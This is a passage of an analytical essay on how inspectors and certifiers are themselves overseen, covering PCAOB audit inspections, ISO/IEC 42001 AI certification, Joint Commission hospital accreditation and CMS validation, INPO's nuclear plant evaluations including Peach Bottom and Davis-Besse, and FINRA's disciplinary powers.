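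PCAOB inspection is in one respect more secretive than peer review was. The PCAOB publishes the part of each report that describes deficient audits, but withholds its criticism of the firm's quality control if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months. Under peer review, the AICPA published such criticism once the review was complete. The PCAOB's policy gives a firm a strong reason to fix the problem, since doing so keeps the criticism private. But it also means that a client choosing an auditor may not learn about a weakness for a year, or ever. When Hilary and Lennox asked the PCAOB why it withholds the criticism, it told them only that Congress had made the decision.

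### Whether the change helped

The PCAOB seems to have trusted peer reviews when it began inspecting audit firms. Lennox and Pittman (2010) found that it used peer review reports to target weaker firms in its first round of inspections. Many firms then left the peer review programme. The study also found that clients did not treat PCAOB reports as a useful signal of an auditor's quality, and concluded that outsiders knew less about audit firms than before. According to the trade magazine CFO, Lennox still saw value in peer reviews because they gave an overall verdict on a firm, which PCAOB reports do not.

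Two later studies are more favourable to the PCAOB. In one, *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2017) studied how auditors assess a company's internal checks on its accounts. When inspectors found more faults in a firm's assessments, the firm went on to criticise more clients' checks and charge higher fees. The firms also issued more criticism to clients whose accounts really were misstated, which suggests that their judgement had improved and that they had not simply become more defensive.

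Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors in foreign countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with auditors in those that did not. Auditors subject to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups had not differed in these ways before inspections began.

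These findings do not contradict Lennox and Pittman's, because an inspection can make an auditor more careful even if the public learns little from the report. But neither of the later studies compares public inspectors with peer reviewers. Lamoreaux compares auditors who might face an inspection with auditors who would not, which shows that inspection is better than no inspection. A well-funded peer review with access to any file might have done some of the same good. Löhlein (2016) notes in *From peer review to PCAOB inspections*, a survey of research on both systems, that the choice between them remains controversial.

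### Leaks and political pressure

Independence from the firms did not prevent corruption at the PCAOB. In 2015 KPMG, which had been getting poor inspection results, hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Another PCAOB employee, who wanted a job at KPMG, later leaked newer lists. KPMG partners used the lists to have staff review those audits and improve the files before the inspectors came. The scheme came to light in 2017 after a KPMG partner reported it. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50m to settle SEC charges over the leak and over cheating on internal training exams.

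Advance notice of which audits will be inspected is valuable to a firm because inspectors see only a small sample. Suppose a firm performs 1,000 audits, 300 of them deficient, and inspectors pick 50 at random. They should find about 15 deficient audits. If the firm knows which 50 they will pick, it can fix those 15 and get a perfect score while the other 285 remain deficient. Inspectors can limit the damage from leaks by choosing the sample late and telling few colleagues. A waiting period before inspectors can join the firms they inspect, like the one for auditors who join their clients, would weaken the motive to leak.

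The PCAOB also depends on the SEC, and through it on the government of the day. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court let the PCAOB continue but struck down the rule that the SEC could remove PCAOB members only for good cause. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped that provision, but in July the PCAOB's chair left at the request of the SEC's new chairman, and the SEC has since installed a new board.

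Large audit firms can no longer cut off their inspector's funds, but they can still lobby the people who appoint its leaders. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) raises the possibility that the SEC or the new board is softening inspection findings for the largest and most politically influential firms, but does not establish it. It also credits the pressure of inspections with a substantial improvement in auditing, which would also produce fewer findings. Back-checks by someone outside the PCAOB could help distinguish the two explanations.

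## Accreditation, and who checks the inspectors

The PCAOB inspects American audit firms, and the SEC oversees the PCAOB. Most private certifiers have no government agency directly above them. Instead, an accreditor assesses them, and other accreditors assess that accreditor. Each layer gives the one below it a reason to be careful, but only if someone is likely to notice carelessness.

### The chain above a certificate

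To be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, an AI company has to adopt an AI policy, make particular people responsible for it, assess the risks and effects of its systems, choose controls, audit itself and fix the problems it finds. The company decides which of its activities the certificate will cover, then hires a certifier.

The certifier follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for auditing management systems. Its auditors first read the company's documents to see whether the company is ready, then visit to see whether staff do what the documents describe. Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year. The certifier may not also advise the company on its management system. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements specific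 to AI, including what auditors must know about it.

A national accreditor checks the certifier under ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditors. Its assessors visit the certifier's offices, read a sample of audit files and watch some of the auditors at work at a client's site. The certifier pays for this. Many countries have a single accreditor, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, while in the United States several compete.

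Accreditors sign an agreement to recognise one another's work, so that a certificate granted under one of them counts abroad. To stay in the agreement, each must let staff from other accreditors evaluate it every few years. No higher body accredits them, so the chain of oversight ends in peer review, as it did in American accountancy before 2002.

There are dozens of accreditors, so they have less reason to fear retaliation for a harsh review than the five largest audit firms did. But an accreditor with a national monopoly rarely competes with the ones it evaluates, and among accountants, reviewers who didn't compete with a firm were more lenient. Expelling an accreditor would also cast doubt on every certificate that relies on its accreditation, including those of careful companies, so evaluators have good reason to ask for corrections instead.

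The extra layers may do little to make any one audit honest. In the earlier example, an auditor who refused to soften a report would lose an expected $50,000 in business. If an accreditor examines 2 percent of a certifier's audits and recognises a softened report half the time, the chance of discovery is 1 percent, so the certifier would have to lose more than $5m when caught for honesty to pay. An accreditor that finds a fault will usually ask the certifier to correct it, which costs far less. The accreditors' peers examine an even smaller share of the audits at the bottom. The chain is probably better at excluding certifiers with untrained staff or no procedures than at catching a competent one that does a client a favour.

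### What the certificate attests

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests that, judging by the evidence the auditors sampled, the company's management system met the standard for the activities listed. It doesn't attest that any AI model is safe, or that the company would hold back a model that failed a test. Each company decides how much risk it will accept, so two companies can hold the same certificate even if one accepts ten times as much risk as the other. A company can also leave its most dangerous research outside the certificate's scope, and the certificate will still be accurate.

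Certification had the same weakness in the chemical industry, where auditors approved plants' management systems but emissions did not measurably fall. The certificate still has some value, because a company with a working management system keeps records of who assessed a risk and who approved a release, which an inspector will need when investigating a violation.

ISO/IEC 42006 is too new to have much of a track record. American hospitals offer better evidence on whether checking the inspectors helps, because for decades the government sent its own inspectors to hospitals that a private accreditor had just approved.

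### How accreditation gets a hospital paid

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans, pays only hospitals that meet its conditions, such as those on nursing, infection control and fire safety. A hospital can have a state agency inspect it on behalf of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme. Or it can pay a CMS-approved private accreditor to inspect it, and if it earns accreditation, CMS will deem it to have met the conditions.

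The Joint Commission, a non-profit, is the largest of these accreditors. GAO's *Medicare* (2004) found that it accredited 82 percent of the hospitals in Medicare in 2002. Those hospitals received $98bn, or 90 percent of Medicare's hospital spending. Accreditation is voluntary, but a hospital that lost it and then failed a state inspection would lose its Medicare income. A threat to withdraw accreditation should therefore worry the managers of almost any hospital with serious problems.

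The Joint Commission, a hospital accreditor, had close ties to the hospitals and doctors it judged. In 2004, associations of hospitals, doctors and dentists chose 21 of its 29 board members, and only six members represented the public. Hospitals also pay their accreditor's fees and can move to another accreditor or to state inspection. GAO's *Hospital Accreditation* (2006) reports that since 1986 the Joint Commission has had an affiliate, Joint Commission Resources, that advises hospitals. A hospital could therefore buy advice from an affiliate of the organisation that accredited it.

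Congress also protected the Joint Commission from its overseer. When Congress created Medicare in 1965, it wrote the Joint Commission's role into the statute and barred the government from setting stricter health and safety standards for hospitals than the Joint Commission's. Congress lifted that ban in 1972, but CMS still could not put the Joint Commission's hospital programme on probation or end its authority, as it could with every other accreditor. Congress ended this special status in 2008.

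### Inspecting the same hospital twice

CMS checked accreditors through validation surveys, which worked much like the back-checks in Gujarat. Within 60 days of an accreditor's visit, state inspectors carried out a full inspection without knowing what the accreditor had found. A deficiency was serious if it substantially limited the hospital's ability to give adequate care or endangered its patients. When state inspectors found a serious deficiency, CMS looked for a matching finding in the accreditor's report. If there was none, CMS considered whether the problem had probably existed at the time of the accreditor's visit. The Joint Commission could dispute the conclusion and offer evidence.

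GAO examined results from fiscal years 2000 to 2002 for 500 hospitals that the Joint Commission had accredited. State inspectors found serious deficiencies at 157 of them, and the Joint Commission had missed the deficiencies at 123 of those, or 78 percent. At a Texas hospital, for example, it had missed that nurses were giving drugs in ways that broke the law and that agency staff had too little supervision. At one in Alabama, it had missed that exits lacked emergency lighting and that nobody had inspected a fire alarm that year.

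Just over half of the deficiencies that the Joint Commission missed concerned hospital buildings, including fire safety, where it relied partly on hospitals to assess themselves. But it also missed 60 percent of the deficiencies in patient care (80 of 134).

The Joint Commission's president replied that state inspectors had found its hospitals in compliance with 98 percent of Medicare's requirements (American Medical News, 2004). The figure was correct, since the inspectors had checked about 11,000 requirements across the 500 hospitals and found 241 serious deficiencies. But an accreditor that marked every requirement as met without inspecting any hospitals would also have been right about 98 percent of the time. A better test is how often the accreditor notices when a hospital fails.

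A stronger objection is that the state inspectors were inconsistent. They found serious deficiencies in more than 45 percent of their validation surveys in California, Illinois and Ohio, in less than 10 percent in Florida and New York, and in none in Louisiana. Hospitals probably don't differ that much between states. The figures understate the Joint Commission's misses if inspectors in the lenient states overlooked the same problems it did, and overstate them if inspectors in the strict states exaggerated. Some problems may also have arisen between the two visits, though CMS tried to exclude those. The figures are too rough to rank accreditors with similar results, but inconsistent inspections and timing don't easily explain 123 misses out of 157.

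The concern dates back to at least 1990, when Baine, a GAO director, told a House subcommittee that the government lacked adequate assurance that hospitals inspected by the Joint Commission were complying with Medicare's requirements.

### How the disparity rate can mislead

CMS summarized each accreditor's record as a disparity rate. According to GAO, CMS took the number of hospitals where state inspectors found serious deficiencies, subtracted the number where the accreditor found comparable ones, and divided the result by the number of hospitals in the sample. For the Joint Commission from 2000 to 2002, the rate comes to (157 − 34) / 500, or about 25 percent. A rate of 20 percent or more was supposed to trigger a review of the accreditor's authority.

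Because the formula divides by all the hospitals in the sample, including the good ones, an accreditor's rate can improve without the accreditor getting better at finding problems. GAO's hypothetical examples appear here beside the real figures.

| Case | Hospitals in sample | State finds serious deficiencies | Accreditor finds them too | Share missed | Disparity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many bad hospitals | 200 | 100 | 30 | 70% | 35% |
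| Fewer bad hospitals | 200 | 50 | 15 | 70% | 18% |
| Accreditor finds nothing | 79 | 14 | 0 | 100% | 18% |
| Joint Commission, 2000–2002 | 500 | 157 | 34 | 78% | 25% |

An accreditor that misses every bad hospital can therefore stay below the 20 percent threshold if bad hospitals are rare enough. Reporting the share of bad hospitals that the accreditor missed would have avoided this problem. A CMS official told GAO that the threshold had no empirical basis and reflected what the agency believed Congress would accept.

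CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), a new federal rule, gives the most recent figures from a normal year, fiscal 2019. Accreditors missed at least one serious deficiency in 42 percent of hospital validation surveys. The rates for other providers ranged from 8 percent for home health agencies to 46 percent for small rural hospitals in a separate Medicare category. State inspectors visited only 99 of 3,332 accredited hospitals, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Even with that margin, the hospital rate is well above the 20 percent threshold.

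CMS could now end the Joint Commission's authority over hospitals, but the threat is not very credible. In a study of hospitals between 2014 and 2017, the Joint Commission accredited 2,847 and state agencies inspected 1,063. If CMS withdrew its approval and the hospitals didn't find another accreditor, the states would have to inspect almost four times as many hospitals as they do now. A public regulator can come to depend on a private inspector, much as a self-regulatory body depends on its largest member.

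### Watching the inspectors at work

CMS suspended its repeat inspections during the Covid-19 pandemic, and in June 2026 it decided not to resume them. Under the new rule, which takes effect on 16 June 2027, government observers will accompany the accreditor's inspectors. CMS will calculate a "process disparity rate", the share of Medicare's conditions that the inspectors should have examined but did not. If they examined 75 of the 100 conditions they should have, the rate is 25 percent.

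Accreditors and hospitals had asked for this change. They argued that two inspections weeks apart can differ because the hospital has changed, and that a second full inspection is a burden. Observers can also see why inspectors miss things, which a repeat inspection cannot show. In a trial in 2018 and 2019, observers saw some inspectors stick to a timetable when a problem needed more investigation, and accept a hospital's word without checking it. Some also spent so long briefing managers that they had too little time to inspect.

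But the new rate measures whether inspectors look at each condition, not whether they reach the right conclusion. Inspectors who examined all 100 conditions and wrongly approved every one would score zero, the best possible rate. The observers may notice such mistakes, and the rule lets CMS act on deficiencies they find, but the published rate would not reflect the mistakes.

People also tend to work harder when someone is watching. GAO made this point in 2004 about a trial of the Joint Commission's new inspection method, in which observers from the commission's head office accompanied each inspector. GAO had earlier found that state nursing home inspectors may be more attentive when federal inspectors observe them. CMS worried that accreditors would send their best teams to observed inspections, and was reassured when the same inspectors rarely appeared twice. That is evidence against hand-picked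 teams, but ordinary teams can also work more carefully when observed.

Sending observers unannounced would not solve this problem, since the inspectors would see them as soon as they arrived, but it would stop the inspectors from preparing. The rule calls for unannounced observers, but in the trials CMS had to tell accreditors in advance so that both teams could enter the hospital together, and it has said that it may not always enforce the requirement. A few repeat inspections in addition to the observed ones would have kept a check on accuracy at a modest cost.

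### How rarely hospitals lose accreditation

Hospitals seldom lose accreditation even when an accreditor finds problems. The Joint Commission inspected 1,524 hospitals for accreditation in 2003. It accredited 320 outright, 1,191 on condition that they made improvements, and 13 under a more serious conditional status, and it issued no preliminary denials.

A low rate of denial could mean that hospitals fix their problems when told to, which is what patients need. Closing a hospital can also do more harm than a deficiency its staff could correct in a month. But this does not explain why some providers kept their accreditation after Medicare expelled them for breaking its conditions, as CMS (2026) reported in a memo to inspectors. The new rule requires accreditors to withdraw accreditation in such cases. A regulator should rarely have to order this, because the government has already made the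 hard decision and the accreditor only has to follow it.

The memo also describes accreditors that gave facilities advance notice of inspections, or let them choose periods when they would not be inspected. The new rule defines an unannounced inspection and makes Medicare's own conditions the minimum every accreditor must apply.

It also restricts consulting. Accreditors may not run mock inspections for a client before its initial inspection or in the 12 months before a re-accreditation, according to CMS (2026). Since hospitals renew their accreditation every three years, an accreditor can still sell mock inspections for about two of those years. The restriction makes hospitals less likely to rehearse with their accreditor just before an inspection, but the accreditor still has consulting income to lose.

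### Whether patients do better

An accreditor could miss many deficiencies and still improve care, for instance by spreading good methods. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) looked for such an effect by comparing 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspect. It used records of about 4.2 million Medicare patients aged 65 or over who were admitted for one of 15 common medical conditions or six common types of surgery, and adjusted for how ill they were.

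| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' own rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Accredited hospitals had significantly fewer readmissions among medical patients, while state-inspected hospitals had slightly better patient ratings. The difference in deaths among medical patients did not meet Lam and colleagues' preset threshold for significance. If it were real and caused by accreditation, it would mean four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, a worthwhile reduction. Hospitals that the Joint Commission accredited did no better than those with other accreditors.

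The study is observational, so it shows how the two groups of hospitals differed but not what effect accreditation had. Hospitals chose whether to seek accreditation, and Advisory Board (2018) reports that Ashish Jha, a co-author of the study, said large, wealthy hospitals were more likely to have the Joint Commission's approval. If such hospitals do better anyway, the comparison makes accreditation look more effective than it is. If they also attract sicker patients, in ways the records don't capture, the comparison could hide a benefit. Following hospitals that switched from one system to the other would help, though they might have switched for reasons that also affected their patients.

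The comparison is also between two kinds of inspection, so even a perfect study that found no difference would show only that private accreditors do about as well as state inspectors, not that hospitals would be just as safe if nobody inspected them.

Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objected that researchers should measure the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve. He also cited a count of earlier studies in which 13 percent were neutral, 5 percent mixed and 2 percent negative, which leaves about 80 percent favourable. He wrote in the bulletin of the American College of Surgeons, which helped choose the Joint Commission's board. His objection is reasonable, because an accreditor that concentrates on infection control should get credit for fewer infections even if total deaths barely change. But measuring those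 outcomes also makes a favourable result easier to get, because a hospital preparing for an inspection will improve whatever the inspectors measure, whether or not patients benefit.

Some evidence suggests that hospitals behave differently during inspections. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined Medicare admissions at 1,984 hospitals in the three weeks before and after a Joint Commission visit. Thirty-day mortality was roughly 0.1 percentage points lower among patients admitted during the week of the visit. The effect is small and its cause is uncertain, but it suggests that staff were more careful while inspectors were in the building, so inspectors may see better care than patients usually get.

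### What outsiders get to see

Patients, insurers and legislators usually have to rely on whatever the inspector makes public, and a certificate is the least informative thing an inspector can publish. All 500 hospitals in GAO's sample were accredited, yet state inspectors found serious deficiencies at 31 percent of them. A patient who knew only that a hospital was accredited could not tell whether it was one of those.

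Patients can use grades to distinguish between hospitals if inspectors use the whole scale. In 2003 the Joint Commission put 99 percent of hospitals in its top two categories. That would let a patient separate the best fifth from the rest, but would hardly identify the worst. Accounting firms' clients did respond to the graded opinions that peer reviewers published, even though few were bad. But a firm that stands to lose customers over a grade will press harder for a better one.

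A full published report lets outsiders judge how serious a problem is and whether the firm fixed it. It also lets a later investigator see what the inspectors missed. But managers may tell inspectors less if they expect it to be made public, which is why American nuclear operators keep their inspection reports confidential. Federal law generally prevents CMS from publishing accreditors' reports on hospitals. CMS proposed that accreditors send it every report, but dropped this from the final rule. It can still ask for individual reports.

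Even a full report doesn't show how often the inspector misses problems, and readers need that rate to know how far to trust it. In GAO's sample, the Joint Commission missed serious deficiencies at 123 hospitals, and state inspectors found none at another 343. If the Joint Commission had given all 466 a clean report, 26 percent of those reports would have been wrong, and the share would be higher if it had criticised some of the 343. So a clean report lowered the chance of a serious deficiency from 31 percent to 26 percent at best. If the Joint Commission had missed only 10 percent of bad hospitals, a clean report would have lowered that chance to about 4 percent.

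An error rate can also be published without naming any member, so it avoids most of the harm to candour that full reports can cause. The embarrassment falls on the inspector, who then has a reason to be accurate. The new Medicare rule partly does this by requiring accreditors that perform badly to produce a plan of correction, which CMS will publish. One opponent complained that this could affect which accreditor hospitals choose, and CMS replied that it wanted hospitals to make an informed choice. That would help if hospitals want a strict accreditor, but a hospital with problems to hide could use the information to find a lenient one.

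Error rates are also more useful when they are recent. CMS published its fiscal year 2022 report on accreditors in September 2025, according to Medical Laboratory Observer's *A summary of the CMS report to congress* (2025). By then, a hospital inspected in 2022 would have been due for its next inspection.

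## Sanctions: nuclear operators and stockbrokers

An honest report deters a firm only if a bad finding has consequences. Supporters of self-regulation often cite two American bodies, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and FINRA, which respond to bad findings in nearly opposite ways. INPO embarrasses a plant's chief executive in front of other chief executives and tells the public nothing. FINRA publishes its cases, fines its members and can put them out of business.

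### How INPO grades a plant

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The industry founded INPO that year on the recommendation of a panel President Carter had set up, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Membership was voluntary, but every utility that runs a nuclear plant joined. The 2007 *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, counted 27 members and noted that the operators had never left.

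Chief executives and other senior industry managers make up INPO's board, and every member attends its annual conference, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. INPO aims for excellence rather than regulatory compliance, so its evaluators can criticise a plant that has broken no federal rule.

Austin (1988), an executive at Philadelphia Electric, sent the NRC papers that show how an INPO evaluation works. INPO staff and employees lent by other utilities watch people at work and compare what they see with written objectives. They write up shortcomings as findings, each with a recommendation. In 1985, for example, one team found that managers at the company's Peach Bottom plant were not involved enough in monitoring and coaching their staff, and recommended that they watch operators and maintenance crews more often. INPO presents the findings to the chief executive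 in person and grades the plant. The lowest grade was then 5, or "marginal". A plant that did badly could expect an early return visit.

*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, describes how INPO's president showed the grades to the assembled chief executives, company by company, at the annual conference. The head of a badly run plant had to sit among his peers while they saw his company's grade. The public saw neither the grades nor the reports, so outsiders could not judge whether INPO was strict.

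Insurers do see the reports. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited insured Philadelphia Electric on the condition that INPO send it every evaluation. According to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), INPO's standards are still a key reference for insurers deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Devanney, a blogger who much prefers INPO's inspectors to the NRC's, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also argues that the Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents, makes the operators insure one another. If one plant has a disaster, the owners of the others may have to help pay for it.

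INPO cannot fine a member or close a plant, but the NRC can do both. The two have agreed in their *Memorandum of Agreement* to consult each other about technical information.

### Peach Bottom

Rees treats Peach Bottom as the great test of INPO's strength. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a confidential letter to a committee of Philadelphia Electric's board. The letter is among the papers Austin sent to the NRC.

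In December 1984 INPO's evaluators told the company's two top executives that performance at the plant was declining. Managers and supervisors avoided confronting poor work, partly because the plant's managers expected head office to overrule them if they enforced high standards. INPO brought its next evaluation forward to December 1985 and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". The executives were defensive when they discussed the results with INPO, so Pate sent a special letter. In April 1986 INPO sent a small team to check progress, and Pate went to Philadelphia to meet the two executives privately.

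In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 over a series of operator errors, according to the agency. INPO evaluated the plant again in October, found some improvement and raised the grade to 4. In November the NRC's chairman met the company's chief executive.

Late that year the company hired six engineers from General Electric and put them on the shifts to make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to the company's managers about the operators' behavior, but this had no effect, so they went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. Witnesses later told the company's investigators about rubber-band fights and video games in the control room, and about one occasion when everyone in it was asleep.

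The chief executive then asked INPO for help, and it formed a five-person industry panel to advise on the recovery. In August the company sent the NRC a recovery plan that it had not properly reviewed with the panel. Pate told the board's committee that month that the company still managed its nuclear plants in the same way and that any improvements were unlikely to last. In September the chief operating officer told Pate that a consulting firm had found no problem at head office. The next day the firm's president told Pate that it had found a problem there, and that he had told the company so weeks earlier. INPO's evaluation that month gave the plant another 5. When INPO went through the results with the chief executive, he asked why it was raising these problems when the company had just reorganised.

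In December the company at first refused to let INPO see the records of its internal investigation, and agreed only after Pate insisted. INPO's manager found about seven inches of paper, mostly interview records, and no written analysis.

In his letter of 11 January 1988, Pate blamed the executives. He pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their posts while nobody at head office seemed to have faced any consequences. INPO supplied a copy for every director and asked the company to give others to the NRC's chairman, the plant's co-owners and the company's insurer. The company forwarded the letter to the NRC and wrote that it raised "no new substantive issues".

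By August the company had a new chairman and chief executive, as well as a new head of nuclear operations. The NRC had also imposed the largest civil penalty it had ever given a utility (NRC 1988). Zech, the NRC's chairman, promised that Peach Bottom would stay shut until the NRC was satisfied that the plant was safe for the public. It reopened in 1989.

INPO did well here at detecting problems and reporting them honestly, at least to the company. It identified the management problem more than two years before the shutdown and kept describing it to people who did not want to hear it. But it missed the sleeping, which contractors reported, and it raised the plant's grade only five months before the NRC closed the plant.

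INPO's sanctions look weaker still. The plant ran for 15 months after INPO first gave it a grade of 5, and the executives could ignore INPO as long as the only result was another letter. Pate's harshest letter came nine months after the shutdown, when the company needed the NRC's permission to reopen and knew that the NRC would read it. The letter probably helped remove the executives, but the directors also had to consider a closed plant and an angry regulator.

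### Davis-Besse

INPO and the NRC both knew that Peach Bottom was in trouble, but neither recognised the danger at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, in time. In March 2002 workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the high-pressure water there. The damage had built up over several years, during which both bodies had inspected the plant. The NRC's staff had wanted the lid inspected by the end of 2001, but the NRC let the owner keep the plant running until February 2002.

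A public backstop adds little if it misses the same faults as the private body. Suppose INPO and the NRC each miss 30 percent of serious faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 9 percent of serious faults will escape both. But if the NRC inspects plants less closely when INPO rates them well, that share rises towards 30 percent.

The NRC seems to be moving in that direction. Camacho reports that it plans fewer inspections and that its chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified many of its plans by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Nieh describes INPO's process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". A former NRC official told Camacho that the agency has in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO. The two bodies jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the country's official account of its nuclear safety.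 If INPO is as good as Nieh thinks, fewer federal inspections may do little harm at first. But executives worry about low INPO grades partly because the NRC might act, and with fewer inspections the NRC will find fewer problems itself.

### Why the pressure worked, and whether it still will

Nuclear utilities had less to gain from one another's failures than most companies do. In 1979 they were mostly regional monopolies, so a customer in Philadelphia could not switch to a utility in Ohio after a scandal. They could share what they knew about running a reactor without helping a competitor, and a chief executive who criticised another was not trying to take his customers. Their reputations were also unusually closely linked. Camacho notes that the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011 halted an expected nuclear revival in the United States and spurred Germany to close its plants. The NRC could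 also shut a reactor, whereas few trade associations can count on a regulator to shut down a member's operations.

These conditions are hard to find elsewhere. In 2010 the White House commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered proposing a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Oil companies, however, compete for drilling rights, and oil buyers can easily switch suppliers. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, told Claims Journal that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

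Competition has grown in the nuclear industry too. The head of the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, said plants that sell in competitive wholesale markets were under "significant economic stress", according to Power Magazine's *Under Competitive Pressure, Nuclear Industry Doing All It Can, NEI Head Says*. A plant losing money has more to gain from putting off maintenance, and its owner may be less willing to tell others how it cuts costs.

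The companies designing new kinds of reactor may be harder for INPO to influence. Only one of nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, according to Camacho. An adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit, and another company, Oklo, hopes to join as early as this year. INPO has signed confidentiality agreements with seven more reactor companies, so it may yet recruit many of them, and most are still years from generating power. But a start-up that hasn't built its reactor has little to lose by staying out, while the established operators would share the damage if it had an accident. Insurers could give start-ups a stronger reason to join by refusing to cover reactors outside INPO.

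### Whether plants became safer

American nuclear plants have become more reliable. They produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and have produced around 90 percent since the early 2000s, according to the Energy Information Administration. Camacho cites a 1998 MIT modelling study that concluded INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power.

It is hard to know how much of this to credit to INPO. Every operator joined, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, as they did for chemical plants. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and owners closed some of their weaker plants. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) attributes two decades of improvement to several causes, including the utilities' safety culture, a strong regulator and INPO.

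The lack of another accident like Three Mile Island is encouraging, but it is limited evidence that INPO prevents accidents. Suppose INPO had no effect and serious accidents happened on average once in every 4,000 years of running a reactor. A hundred reactors running for 40 years would then have one accident on average, and a 37 percent chance of having none. The Davis-Besse plant also came close to having a serious accident.

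Even if INPO deserves most of the credit, following its advice often saves utilities money. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10m, so a utility has good reason to follow advice that prevents one. Responsible Care, which had no real penalties, may have reduced accidents for a similar reason. INPO's record is therefore strong evidence that an industry body can teach its members to run plants well, but weaker evidence that it can make them give up something profitable.

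### A body that brokers cannot leave

FINRA has much more power over its members. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains that because brokerages have to belong to FINRA, expulsion from it amounts to expulsion from the industry.

Members' fees pay for most of FINRA's work. Its public governors must outnumber its industry governors, but the Council on Foreign Relations reports a continuing concern about "composition drift", in which public governors develop conflicts of interest and the board gradually neglects the public's priorities. Counting seats would not reveal this drift, since a governor can be officially independent and still hope for work from the industry.

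A body that can keep its fines may be tempted to look for violations that bring in money. It may also prefer fines to expulsion, because an expelled firm pays nothing the next year. *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* states that FINRA's operating budget assumes no fines and that fines do not affect staff pay. The board can spend fine money only on certain purposes, such as new technology, training and investor education. In 2025 FINRA imposed $74.2m in fines and spent $84.9m on those purposes, with the other $10.7m coming from its reserves and operating surplus. FINRA still benefits from fines, because without them it would have to find the money elsewhere or spend less, but no department depends on meeting a target for fines.

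To detect misconduct, FINRA examines firms and uses computers to monitor trading across American stock and options markets. It also received 11,908 complaints from investors in 2024, according to its *Key Statistics*. It can compel members and their staff to testify. *How Wells Notice Ruling Signals Future Of SEC Enforcement* (Soto and Bustillo, 2026) reports that the SEC ruled in May 2026 that FINRA keeps this power even after it has warned someone that it may bring charges. Pate, by contrast, had to argue with Philadelphia Electric to see its file on sleeping operators.

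### How FINRA punishes

FINRA had 3,184 member firms at the end of 2025, after 163 left and 98 joined during the year, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates*. Those firms employed 639,723 registered brokers, according to FINRA. The table gives FINRA's own penalty figures, which include some cases it handled for stock exchanges.

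| Year | New disciplinary actions | Fines and repaid profits | Firms expelled | Firms suspended | People barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 808 | $60.7m | 2 | 2 | 246 |
| 2021 | 782 | $97.9m | 1 | 3 | 269 |
| 2022 | 743 | $64.4m | 7 | 3 | 227 |
| 2023 | 610 | $103.2m | 5 | 4 | 178 |
| 2024 | 730 | $75.6m | 4 | 4 | 182 |

FINRA expelled about one firm in 800 in 2024. In June 2026 it expelled a New York brokerage whose founders had allegedly traded excessively in customers' accounts to earn millions in revenue (Perera, 2026, *FINRA Expels NY Firm, Bars Founders Over Churning Scheme*). FINRA bars individuals much more often than it expels firms. A bar may deter better than a fine on the firm, because it still applies when a manager changes jobs.

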